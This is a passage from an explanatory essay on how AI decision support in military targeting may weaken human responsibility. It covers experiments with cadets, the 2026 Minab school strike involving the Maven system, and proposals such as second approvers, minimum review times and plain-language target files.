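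Working with a machine for months might build trust that a short survey would miss. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US cadets spent three months in a command exercise with an adviser who helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The researchers randomly assigned a humanoid robot to 41 cadets and a person to 21. At the end, each cadet imagined a war and chose among five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser then recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant killing more civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed it again.

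Few cadets said they were deferring to anyone, and such statements never made up more than 8% of their explanations. Most gave reasons of their own, such as the number of lives saved, and several wrote that they distrusted a computer's morals. One moved only part of the way towards the recommended option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". This is close to what Bandura thinks restrains people, the expectation that they will condemn themselves.

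Every cadet received advice, so the study cannot separate the adviser's influence from the effect of reconsidering the problem with a new argument in mind. The group with a human adviser was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference between human and robot advisers.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a study for the Australian Army, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. The cadets watched videos of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger. Some videos had labels imitating those of computer-vision software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets who saw clear video or of another 27 who saw darker, blurred video.

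Ignoring the labels was sometimes harmful. In one clear scene with a wrong label, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% when a man in military clothing carried a rifle, but 32% when he carried an oddly shaped camera, which means that cadets usually shot the man with the camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

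The experiment had little urgency and reused the same actors, and 27 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, it challenges the assumption that soldiers will pay attention to these tools at all. Writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, the team says that optimists and pessimists share this assumption.

### Whether they feel less responsible

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a Belgian experiment in which cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk to bystanders. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. In morally difficult cases, the AI's input influenced their decisions. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

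This is the most direct experimental support so far for Cummings's idea of a moral buffer. The result for the conservative AI suggests that advice can reduce felt responsibility whatever it recommends, since advice to hold back gives no excuse to someone who wants to attack. But the experiment compared AI advice with working alone, and a human colleague's advice might have had the same effect.

The team also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, without asking about it directly. Studies of obedience such as *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* often do this by asking people to estimate the delay between a keypress and its effect, which seems shorter when the act is voluntary. The cadets' sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases, so a cadet could feel strongly that he had launched the attack and still say he was not fully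 responsible for it.

*Don't blame me* measured how responsible people felt after something had gone wrong. Its 274 participants supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies and had seven seconds to choose an action in each. The screen listed six actions, though for some participants an AI blocked all but four, two or one of them. In the last emergency, the drone crashed no matter what they chose. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

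Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. None of them could have prevented the final crash by choosing a different action, so apparent choice was enough to make people feel responsible. The researchers warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices". A targeting program could, for example, let an officer choose among three weapons without making him consider whether to attack.

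An officer who can only approve or reject a name has more of a choice than a participant with one action. Rejecting a name spares someone, at least for the time being, whereas rejecting the only available action could not save the drone. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. If officers feel as little responsibility as those participants did, they are underestimating how much their choice matters.

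The study is unclear about whether participants with fewer options held the AI more responsible. According to its summary, their judgement of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of options, but the detailed results show a difference between one option and six. If participants with no choice blamed the AI more, that would look like displacement of responsibility, but if they only blamed themselves less, they may have correctly judged that they lacked control.

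The civilian study *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* has a similar problem. Ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 as the AI's role grew, but the scenarios also gave the human less authority, so the lower ratings may have been reasonable.

Some people may seek out a machine to share the responsibility. In the money-sharing experiment in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI gave less to the other person. Those who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. Participants who generally cared more about others used it more often, so the lower payments are probably not due to selfish people choosing the AI. In military targeting, the commanders who adopt the software usually decide whether officers on the targeting staff use it.

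### Why wary soldiers might still approve in seconds

The Israeli participants' wariness seems hard to reconcile with the testimony about 20-second checks. In a footnote, the West Point researchers say that the early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong, and attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They cite the Washington Post investigation, but it also found that some soldiers had skipped the required checks. The experiments and the testimony can both be right if wartime conditions led people to approve recommendations they would have questioned in a survey.

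The West Point cadets had even less time than B, so time pressure alone does not explain the difference. The cadets could see everything they needed in one picture. But an officer cannot read the intelligence on a man's calls, movements and contacts in 20 seconds, so he has to rely on the score or send the file back.

The number of decisions and the past accuracy of the advice also matter. The cadets judged ten aircraft, whereas B. approved dozens of people as targets each day. The West Point advice was wrong about half the time, which gave cadets good reason to rely on their own eyes. The Israeli officers worked from a list that their army considered 90% accurate, and they seldom learned which names were mistakes. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that people follow wrong advice more often when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

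The experiments also left out rank. Participants could refuse a recommendation without penalty, while Israeli officers had superiors demanding more targets and telling them, in effect, to treat Lavender's marking as an order. An officer in that position might distrust the software and approve the strike anyway. The West Point researchers would attribute such an error to the organization's procedures, not to automation bias. In Bandura's terms, the officer may be displacing responsibility onto his superior rather than the machine.

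The strikes in the experiments were imaginary, and it is hard to say how that affected the answers. Real deaths might make people check more carefully. But participants can also reject an imaginary strike without worrying that the target will kill their friends, and they may want to look careful to the researchers.

Officers who distrust targeting software can still approve more strikes than they did without it. An officer might approve 80 of the 100 targets that analysts propose. If software then proposes 1,000 and he distrusts it enough to approve only half, he approves 500 strikes. Shereshevsky considers this growth in the number of lawful targets a more profound danger than deference to the software, although his argument is theoretical. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software.

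### Mechanisms that remain untested

These experiments come close to testing only one of Bandura's mechanisms, displacement of responsibility. None of the military studies reported whether people felt less responsible after advice from a machine than after the same advice from a human, which is the comparison needed to isolate the machine's effect.

These experiments did not test diffusion of responsibility, because participants made their decisions alone. The West Point researchers suggest experiments with teams. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend raising the stakes to find out whether soldiers use AI to diffuse their sense of moral responsibility.

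The experiments also did not test dehumanization. The West Point task could not, because its targets were aircraft. To test it, researchers could give officers the same evidence about a man, identify him to some by a number and a score and to others by his name and a photograph, and compare how many in each group approve the strike.

Research on wording has begun outside the military. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study in which people assigned responsibility for harm differently when they read "Dr. AI advised" than when they read that somebody had used an AI system to advise. The difference was larger among people with less experience of such systems. But the participants judged an event they had read about, and none of the military experiments tested whether calling a person a "detection" makes an officer more willing to approve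 a strike.

The cadets with robot and human advisers heard a moral justification for killing more civilians and a comparison of the death tolls. But some who changed their answers may have sincerely found the argument convincing, so the study does not show that either the justification or the comparison weakened their moral standards.

The experiments also did not test for blaming the victims or disregarding the consequences. To test for disregarding the consequences, researchers could show one group of participants the people killed in a strike they had approved, tell another group only that the building was destroyed, and measure how long each group spends checking the next recommendation.

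## The Maven system and the strike on the Minab school (2026)

In an air campaign, unlike in the experiments, many people may handle a target before anyone fires, and each can assume that someone else has checked it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Officials have since told reporters much about how the target passed through databases, offices and the Maven Smart System.

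### A target every 86 seconds

By March 2026 the US military was using Maven in every regional command. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg planned to give it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

In Cameron Stanley's demonstration, a user proposes a target and chooses a weapon. According to CSIS, the user can also order the strike in the program and watch the result on live video. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports for the news site Semafor that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for the system.

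His sources said the AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. A military base is usually a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance from lists that the United States has compiled over decades. Maven can still rank those entries and suggest weapons for them. When it recommends bombing a building, the building may therefore be a target that people listed long ago and Maven has given a new priority. Lavender, by contrast, could propose people whom no analyst had suspected.

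American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The White House later counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about one every four minutes. These averages do not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because staff had prepared many in advance and worked on them in parallel.

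It is also unclear how many of the first day's targets the software proposed. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, which was used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000. If that number and the number of targets hit are both right, commanders may have attacked nearly everything the system suggested. But journalists may have confused proposals with strikes, so the figures don't reliably show how often officers rejected proposed targets.

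Palantir took some credit for the pace of the strikes. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, asked, "How do you do 2,000 strikes in 48 hours?" and answered that it took sophisticated technology combined with excellent service members. In another interview, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), he predicted that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI.

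### The morning of 28 February

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree"), stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. The building had once belonged to the base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade earlier. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

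The Associated Press reconstructed the morning of the strike from interviews, video and satellite images in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At about 9:40, news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, and staff began calling parents to fetch their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, but they said their own father was on his way. The man heard the explosions ten minutes later.

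Airwars (2026) collected survivors' accounts, which place the first missile strike between 11:16 and 11:20. A second missile followed within about a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal and a teacher moved a group of children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The highest comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults (Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including a fetus. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the maximum at 168. The lower counts are more reliable because investigators matched them to individual people.

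### An old entry and an unread note

American databases listed the whole compound as a Guard facility. In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account of how the school stayed on the list, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes that account. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

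In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A US official told the AP that the staff developing targets did not know the building was a school. In a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in March, one person familiar with the strike said the building had been on the target list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether it was the intended target.

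The military had several later chances to catch the mistake. According to Albergotti, reviewers would recheck targets in the two days before a strike and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so for Minab. Without an older image, a reviewer would have had little reason to doubt the entry. The military also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, but staff cuts had left Central Command with only one, and Bloomberg's sources said no specialist of this kind reviewed the site.

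In July CNN reported a more troubling failure, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes. The platform for developing targets had built-in alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said senior officials had ignored these alerts and that this contributed directly to the strike. Two of them attributed the decision to "expediency", because commanders were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. The United States and Israel chose when to begin the war, so they created much of the time pressure themselves, unlike a patrol under fire.

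By the American account, the same kind of mistake had happened long before Maven, without any AI. In May 1999 an American bomber aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target. Its director told Congress that the relevant databases still listed the embassy at its old address, and that an intelligence officer who doubted the target had told colleagues but failed to stop the attack. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

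### Whose job it was to check

The public accounts show how many people could have left the checking to someone else:

| Party | Reported part in the strike | Whom they expected to catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Recorded the changes at the site | Unknown |
| Target developers | Prepared the target without knowing it was a school | Unknown |
| Some Maven users at Central Command | Relied too heavily on the software | Maven |
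| Senior commanders | Bypassed warnings and approved the strikes | Unknown |
| Palantir | Supplied the software | The government, which supplies the data |

According to Bloomberg's sources, some Maven users expected it to flag stale records and contradictions in the intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. If these accounts are right, some users were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

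An organization can divide a task badly even when everyone in it feels fully responsible, so the strike was not necessarily a case of diffusion of responsibility, though it looks like one. The analyst had written down what he or she saw, which suggests some care. The target developers lacked the crucial fact, and people cannot switch off self-condemnation for a harm they do not know they are about to cause. None of the people involved has spoken publicly about how responsible they felt. Investigators interviewed them, but according to Cohen's sources, Central Command lets only a handful of officers see what they said.

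The Maven users are the most likely example of diffusion in Bandura's sense. Anyone who believes a program will catch outdated intelligence can pass a file along with a clear conscience. B., the Israeli officer, said the machine "did it", meaning it had picked the man. The users at Central Command seem instead to have thought the machine had checked the building. That belief may be harder to recognize as an excuse, because someone who holds it can still care a great deal about accuracy. It may also have been an honest misunderstanding of the software that better training could have corrected.

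Bloomberg's sources could not explain why users expected Maven to do this. CNN's report suggests that the alerts may have appeared in a separate platform and not carried over into Maven, so a user who saw no alert might have concluded that the record was current. If the alerts were instead part of Maven, the users were right to expect them, and the main failure was the commanders' decision to override them. The public reports do not make clear how the two systems were connected.

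The commanders' part is closer to disregarding the consequences than to diffusion of responsibility, since an alert requires a particular person to act. There may have been so many alerts that overriding them became routine, but a large number of alerts is also a reason for worry. A commander who approves every entry without checking it should expect some bad strikes, much as the officers who accepted Lavender's error rate could expect mistakes.

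In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The finding fits CNN's account of ignored warnings, but it applies to a state, and a state can have information that none of the people approving a strike has seen.

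### Software as culprit and as excuse

For the first few weeks, current and former officials mostly blamed people. Those who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and ordinary human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He added that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because software could have spotted the new walls and a simple internet search could have found the school.

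This explains well how the school got onto the list, but not why nobody took it off. Albergotti was also writing six months before Bloomberg reported that staff had relied too much on Maven. The choice between humans and AI is slightly odd anyway, because relying too much on a program is a human error.

Bloomberg's sources named three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on Maven. The site was one of the candidates entered into Maven, which listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list, which had once taken hours, took minutes. With more time, someone might have looked at a recent photograph, though there is no guarantee.

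The recommended day for the strike may have mattered as much as the speed. Iran had ordered its schools to close about an hour before the missiles hit, and parents were already collecting their children. A strike the next morning, based on the same wrong database entry, would probably have destroyed an almost empty building. Maven's ranking may have affected how many people died, even though people made the database error. But human planners might also have chosen to strike a Guard base on the first day.

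The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for additional confirmation. Commanders would have felt that pressure without Maven, and the cuts to civilian-harm staff would have removed a safeguard however targets were chosen. Maven probably made it easier to meet the demand for so many targets. Nothing published so far shows how much of the failure to check came from the software and how much from the hurry.

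Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, which may be correct in the narrow sense that the program worked as designed. Yet after the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software could help prevent such mistakes. It also means that what users had expected from Maven was feasible but not in place when they went to war.

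The company's denial is hard to reconcile with Sankar's remarks in March, when he took credit for faster planning. If planning was faster partly because people checked less, Palantir can't take credit for the speed and deny all responsibility for the missing checks, even if it isn't responsible for the data that people put into its tool. By November the company was emphasizing civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

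In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof thinks it would be a mistake to blame AI for the strike on the school, because the Defense Department had adopted a deeply flawed process for choosing targets. She accepts that AI can make mistakes worse, since bad data leads to bad results and AI produces them at unprecedented speed and scale. She also warns of "moral offloading", in which people calm their qualms by leaving a hard ethical decision to a machine. This is very close to displacement of responsibility.

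Crootof's article implies that blaming AI shields the Pentagon, though she does not quite argue this. If the public accepts that the software failed, the Pentagon can promise better software and leave its commanders and procedures alone. Most of what reporters learned after the article appeared in April supports her. The unconnected databases, the overridden alerts and the missing civilian-harm review were all failures of process. The supplier still bears some responsibility, since designers influence what users believe a program has checked. A screen that showed when someone last verified each target, for example, would make an old record harder to mistake for a new one.

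"Overreliance on AI" is a more careful phrase than "AI error" because it at least implies that someone relied on the system. But it can still direct attention to the staff who used Maven and away from the people who demanded so many targets so quickly. The staff would then be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a process they did not control.

### Denials and the unpublished report

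Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg. Within a week, Cohen reports, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment also pointed to American responsibility. President Trump nonetheless told reporters in March that Iran had hit the school, saying its munitions were "very inaccurate". Evidence from the site pointed to Tomahawks, which are American cruise missiles. Trump claimed that Iran had them too, but munitions experts told CNN (2026) that it did not. In June he said, "I don’t think it was us."

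By July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible. But he also suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be "AI generated", which would be a reason to doubt that the United States had caused the harm at all.

From the outside, these statements fit Bandura's mechanism of disputing the harm. They are weaker evidence about Trump's conscience, since a president may deny a mistake to protect himself politically. Their effect on others may matter more. A planner who would rather not think about the school can tell himself, as the president has said, that nobody will ever know what happened. The military's own wording was milder and oddly statistical. According to Airwars, it said that the attack on the school "correlated" with American strikes on the nearby base.

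The Pentagon usually replies that the investigation is still open. That is a reasonable ground for not naming culprits or confirming details, since early accounts of air strikes are often wrong, but it cannot justify claiming that Iran was responsible. The reply has also become less convincing with time. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

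Cohen's sources also said that commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One source attributed this to "damage control". The previous year, such an assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and the head of the agency that produced it later lost his job. A US official said instead that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at once. The source who had spoken of "damage control" said they could have. Either way, analysts did not do work that might have exposed other outdated targets during the war.

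The independent investigator submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, Reuters reported (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Two weeks after the elections, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still had to rely on evidence available to outsiders for its legal analysis. By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

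## Attempts to restore responsibility (2022–2026)

Bandura argued that societies need institutional safeguards that make cruelty difficult, as well as humane standards, because people can switch off self-condemnation in so many ways. One of these safeguards is open disagreement, because a justification for violence is harder to sustain when other people can question it. The Pentagon began building a safeguard of this kind in 2022 and dismantled most of it in 2025. Officers, researchers and Palantir have proposed or added others, but hardly anyone has tested them on people who choose real targets.

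### A staff to ask about civilians

In August 2022, after the Kabul drone strike and the *New York Times* investigations, the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. Before an attack, staff assigned to the plan were to map where civilians lived and moved, and to update the no-strike list. Afterwards they were to assess reports of harm and pass the lessons on to trainers. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on this, some at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon and others inside Central Command, Africa Command and the Joint Special Operations Command.

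The plan mainly countered disregard for consequences by assigning people to find out who lived near a target and who had died. It also brought in people whose role was to disagree. The Army reopened a school for "red teams", groups that independently look for flaws in a plan, and special operations commanders made training on cognitive bias part of mission rehearsals. Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the Center, told ProPublica that every command's first response to a report of civilian deaths was "No, we didn't kill civilians."

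The best evidence that such efforts work predates 2022. In 2009 General McChrystal restricted air strikes on Afghan homes, and his headquarters tracked civilian casualties. The United Nations counted 828 civilians killed by Afghan and international forces in 2008 and 596 in 2009, although American troop numbers rose. The restrictions and the tracking overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

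There is less evidence for the 2022 plan. Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered reviews of past strikes that had killed civilians and changed procedures as a result. This shows that a commander took the work seriously, but not that fewer civilians died. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), congressional auditors recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set measures of the plan's effect, and the Pentagon declined.

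Responsibility within the programme was also diffuse. It listed 133 actions, but its steering committee did not say which office was responsible for each one until December 2024. Even then, some entries listed only "combatant commands". A specialist adviser could also diffuse responsibility if planners came to see civilians as the adviser's concern and not theirs. Critics instead thought that the laws of war already protected civilians and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate.

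### A programme that shrank before anyone announced a decision

In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting the civilian-protection programme's staff by 65%, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. None chose abolition, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine accepted the 65% cut, and the commands responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations asked to keep everything. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Army's civilian leadership, however, wanted to end the programme.

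By the start of the Iran war, the staff had been cut by nearly 90%, to about two dozen people, some of them part-time. Central Command had asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one. ProPublica had earlier reported that the original team had ten people and that the command had refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. A full staff might still have missed the Minab school, but checking the no-strike list would have been part of its job.

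The Inspector General found that, as of April 2026, Hegseth had not formally announced a decision on the Pentagon's civilian harm programme. But the Pentagon's budget request had cut the programme's funding, and offices acted as if he had decided. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and a database of civilian harm. An official at one command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. This fits Bandura's point about superiors who only hint at what they want, because everyone involved could feel that somebody else had made the choice.

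*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Center shrank from 40 people to nine and that officials said it could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Bryant thinks the Pentagon kept the Center mostly so it could say it was following the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, did tell the Inspector General that the Pentagon was complying because the Center still had full-time staff. The Inspector General replied that the law also assigns the Center particular tasks, and concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm. Just Security says the Pentagon is violating both that policy and federal law. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers made a similar complaint, according to The Intercept (2026).

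A token office could be worse than none if it reassures officials that someone is looking after civilians. In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders Hegseth had polled supported the proposal.

### A named approver and a second signature

Requiring a named officer to record reasons for a strike is meant to counter displacement and diffusion of responsibility. Linda Skitka's flight-simulator experiment suggests that people check a computer more carefully if they expect to have to justify their performance. But a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only if people know in advance that they will have to explain how they decided, and do not know what answer their audience wants. People who know the wanted answer tend to give it, and those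 who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they have done. Written reasons would therefore have done little in an Israeli unit whose superiors were shouting for more targets, unless somebody else was going to read them.

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, uses a hypothetical strike to examine what a commander should do with a machine's advice. At 2:47 a.m., an ally's software recommends the strike with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorize it, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Neither has a procedure to follow, and the commander has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. The strike goes as planned, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

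Australia's defence department published an AI policy in March 2026, but the article says that the policy sets out principles and no standard for this moment. The article sketches five procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each aloud.
- Staff tag recommendations that rest on doubtful or unknown data.
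- A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".
- After the strike, the unit reviews it and records which model it used.

The legal question counters displacement of responsibility most directly, because nobody can answer it by citing the score. The spoken exchange is easier to perform without thinking, and the tag changes the paperwork but does not stop the strike. The article ends by reminding the commander, "You can say no." It offers these measures as drafts and has no results to report.

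Adding a second approver can let more bad targets through. Suppose one officer working alone would miss 20 of every 100 bad targets. Two officers who each check as carefully, and make unrelated mistakes, would both miss only four. But if each relaxes because the other is checking, and misses half, they would both miss 25.

In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions from the computer and to miss problems it had not flagged. The Minab target also had several layers of review, and according to Albergotti, military lawyers scrutinize the list that probably included it. A second approver is more likely to help if he examines the evidence without seeing the first approver's answer.

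On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan US House body that cannot pass laws, heard a broader version of this concern at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing included no response from the people who run the approvals.

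### Slower review, with the evidence first

A minimum review time is meant to counter automation bias and the routinization that Kelman described. For planned targets, it would require fewer staff than it might seem. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, which 14 people could do in one 12-hour shift. A limit on how many files each reviewer handles in a day would stop a command from meeting the rule with exhausted staff. But a reviewer can still leave a file open for ten minutes and approve it unread, and a command can start treating the daily maximum as a quota.

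No published military trial has tested either rule. The closest evidence comes from Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to wait for its answer, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer first. Together, these participants followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so an army that chooses software by user preference may reject the safer design.

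Showing reviewers the raw evidence before the machine's score should make it harder for them to displace responsibility onto the score, because they will have already formed their own view. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer first can make people more independent but also more stubborn, which is dangerous in targeting if a reviewer has wrongly judged someone to be a militant.

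The order in which the screen shows information also makes no difference to a reviewer who has only 20 seconds, so an army would have to combine this remedy with a minimum review time.

Training might also help. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that AI can cause moral deskilling even when it is accurate. They want all training with AI to include training against relying on it too much. In Skitka's crew experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems the computer had failed to flag.

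### Plain files and public counts

Plain-language target files would counter euphemistic labelling and the treatment of people as data. Such a file could name everyone believed to be in the building, give the date it was last observed, and state what would show that the identification was wrong. The experiments on wording make it plausible that this would affect judgement, but nobody has published a test on targeting staff. Changing military language is also hard, as the survival of the term "MAM" showed.

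The 2022 plan included a modest version of this remedy, an instruction to the Joint Staff to standardize the words officers use for degrees of certainty. The Joint Staff put common terms into its manuals, but the Inspector General objected that the manuals were only advisory. The Joint Staff also never set how certain an officer must be that he has identified a target correctly. Plain words can also lose their effect through repetition, and an officer who reads "a family may be present" 40 times a day may come to notice it no more than an acronym.

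Publishing a count of deaths makes the consequences of killing harder to disregard. The duty to publish still has some effect on the Pentagon, even though it is hostile to the programme. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the official count for 2025, which excludes everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Defense One attributes the 153 deaths to the air campaign in Yemen, and most of them to two strikes. A count can therefore mislead if its publisher also decides which deaths to include.

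A count also depends on someone collecting the reports. In May 2026 the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The database that the Army had stopped funding could have helped, although early users had found it unusable. Turse reports that the Center has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of harm. This may let nine people read more reports, but if they accept its assessment that a report is not credible, software will have helped both to propose the strike and to dismiss the report of harm.

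Brian Hudson points out in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would interrupt the routine and give staff time to look for other outdated entries. Requiring one would also give commanders a reason to call fewer incidents grave.

### Palantir's checks and the military's case for speed

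Since the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Besides flagging inconsistencies, the software can now help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information of the kind that would have revealed the school, and must do more to update planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error it flags can remain there unless someone fixes the entry.

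These checks address missing facts more than moral disengagement, and they could save lives while making reviewers feel less responsible. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are out of date, and careful reviewers would find 12 of them. If the software finds 16 and the reviewers stop looking, the number of outdated entries missed falls from eight to four. But those four now look as if they have passed a check, and Skitka's training did not stop people from trusting a computer that gave no warning. Reviewers who kept looking might find two of them. A command could test whether reviewers are still looking by planting outdated entries that the software does not flag, as airport security managers do with fake weapons.

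Palantir has a commercial reason to promote these features. TIME connects the company's emphasis on civilian protection with the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. This motive does not make the checks less useful, but it is a reason to want error rates from someone other than Palantir.

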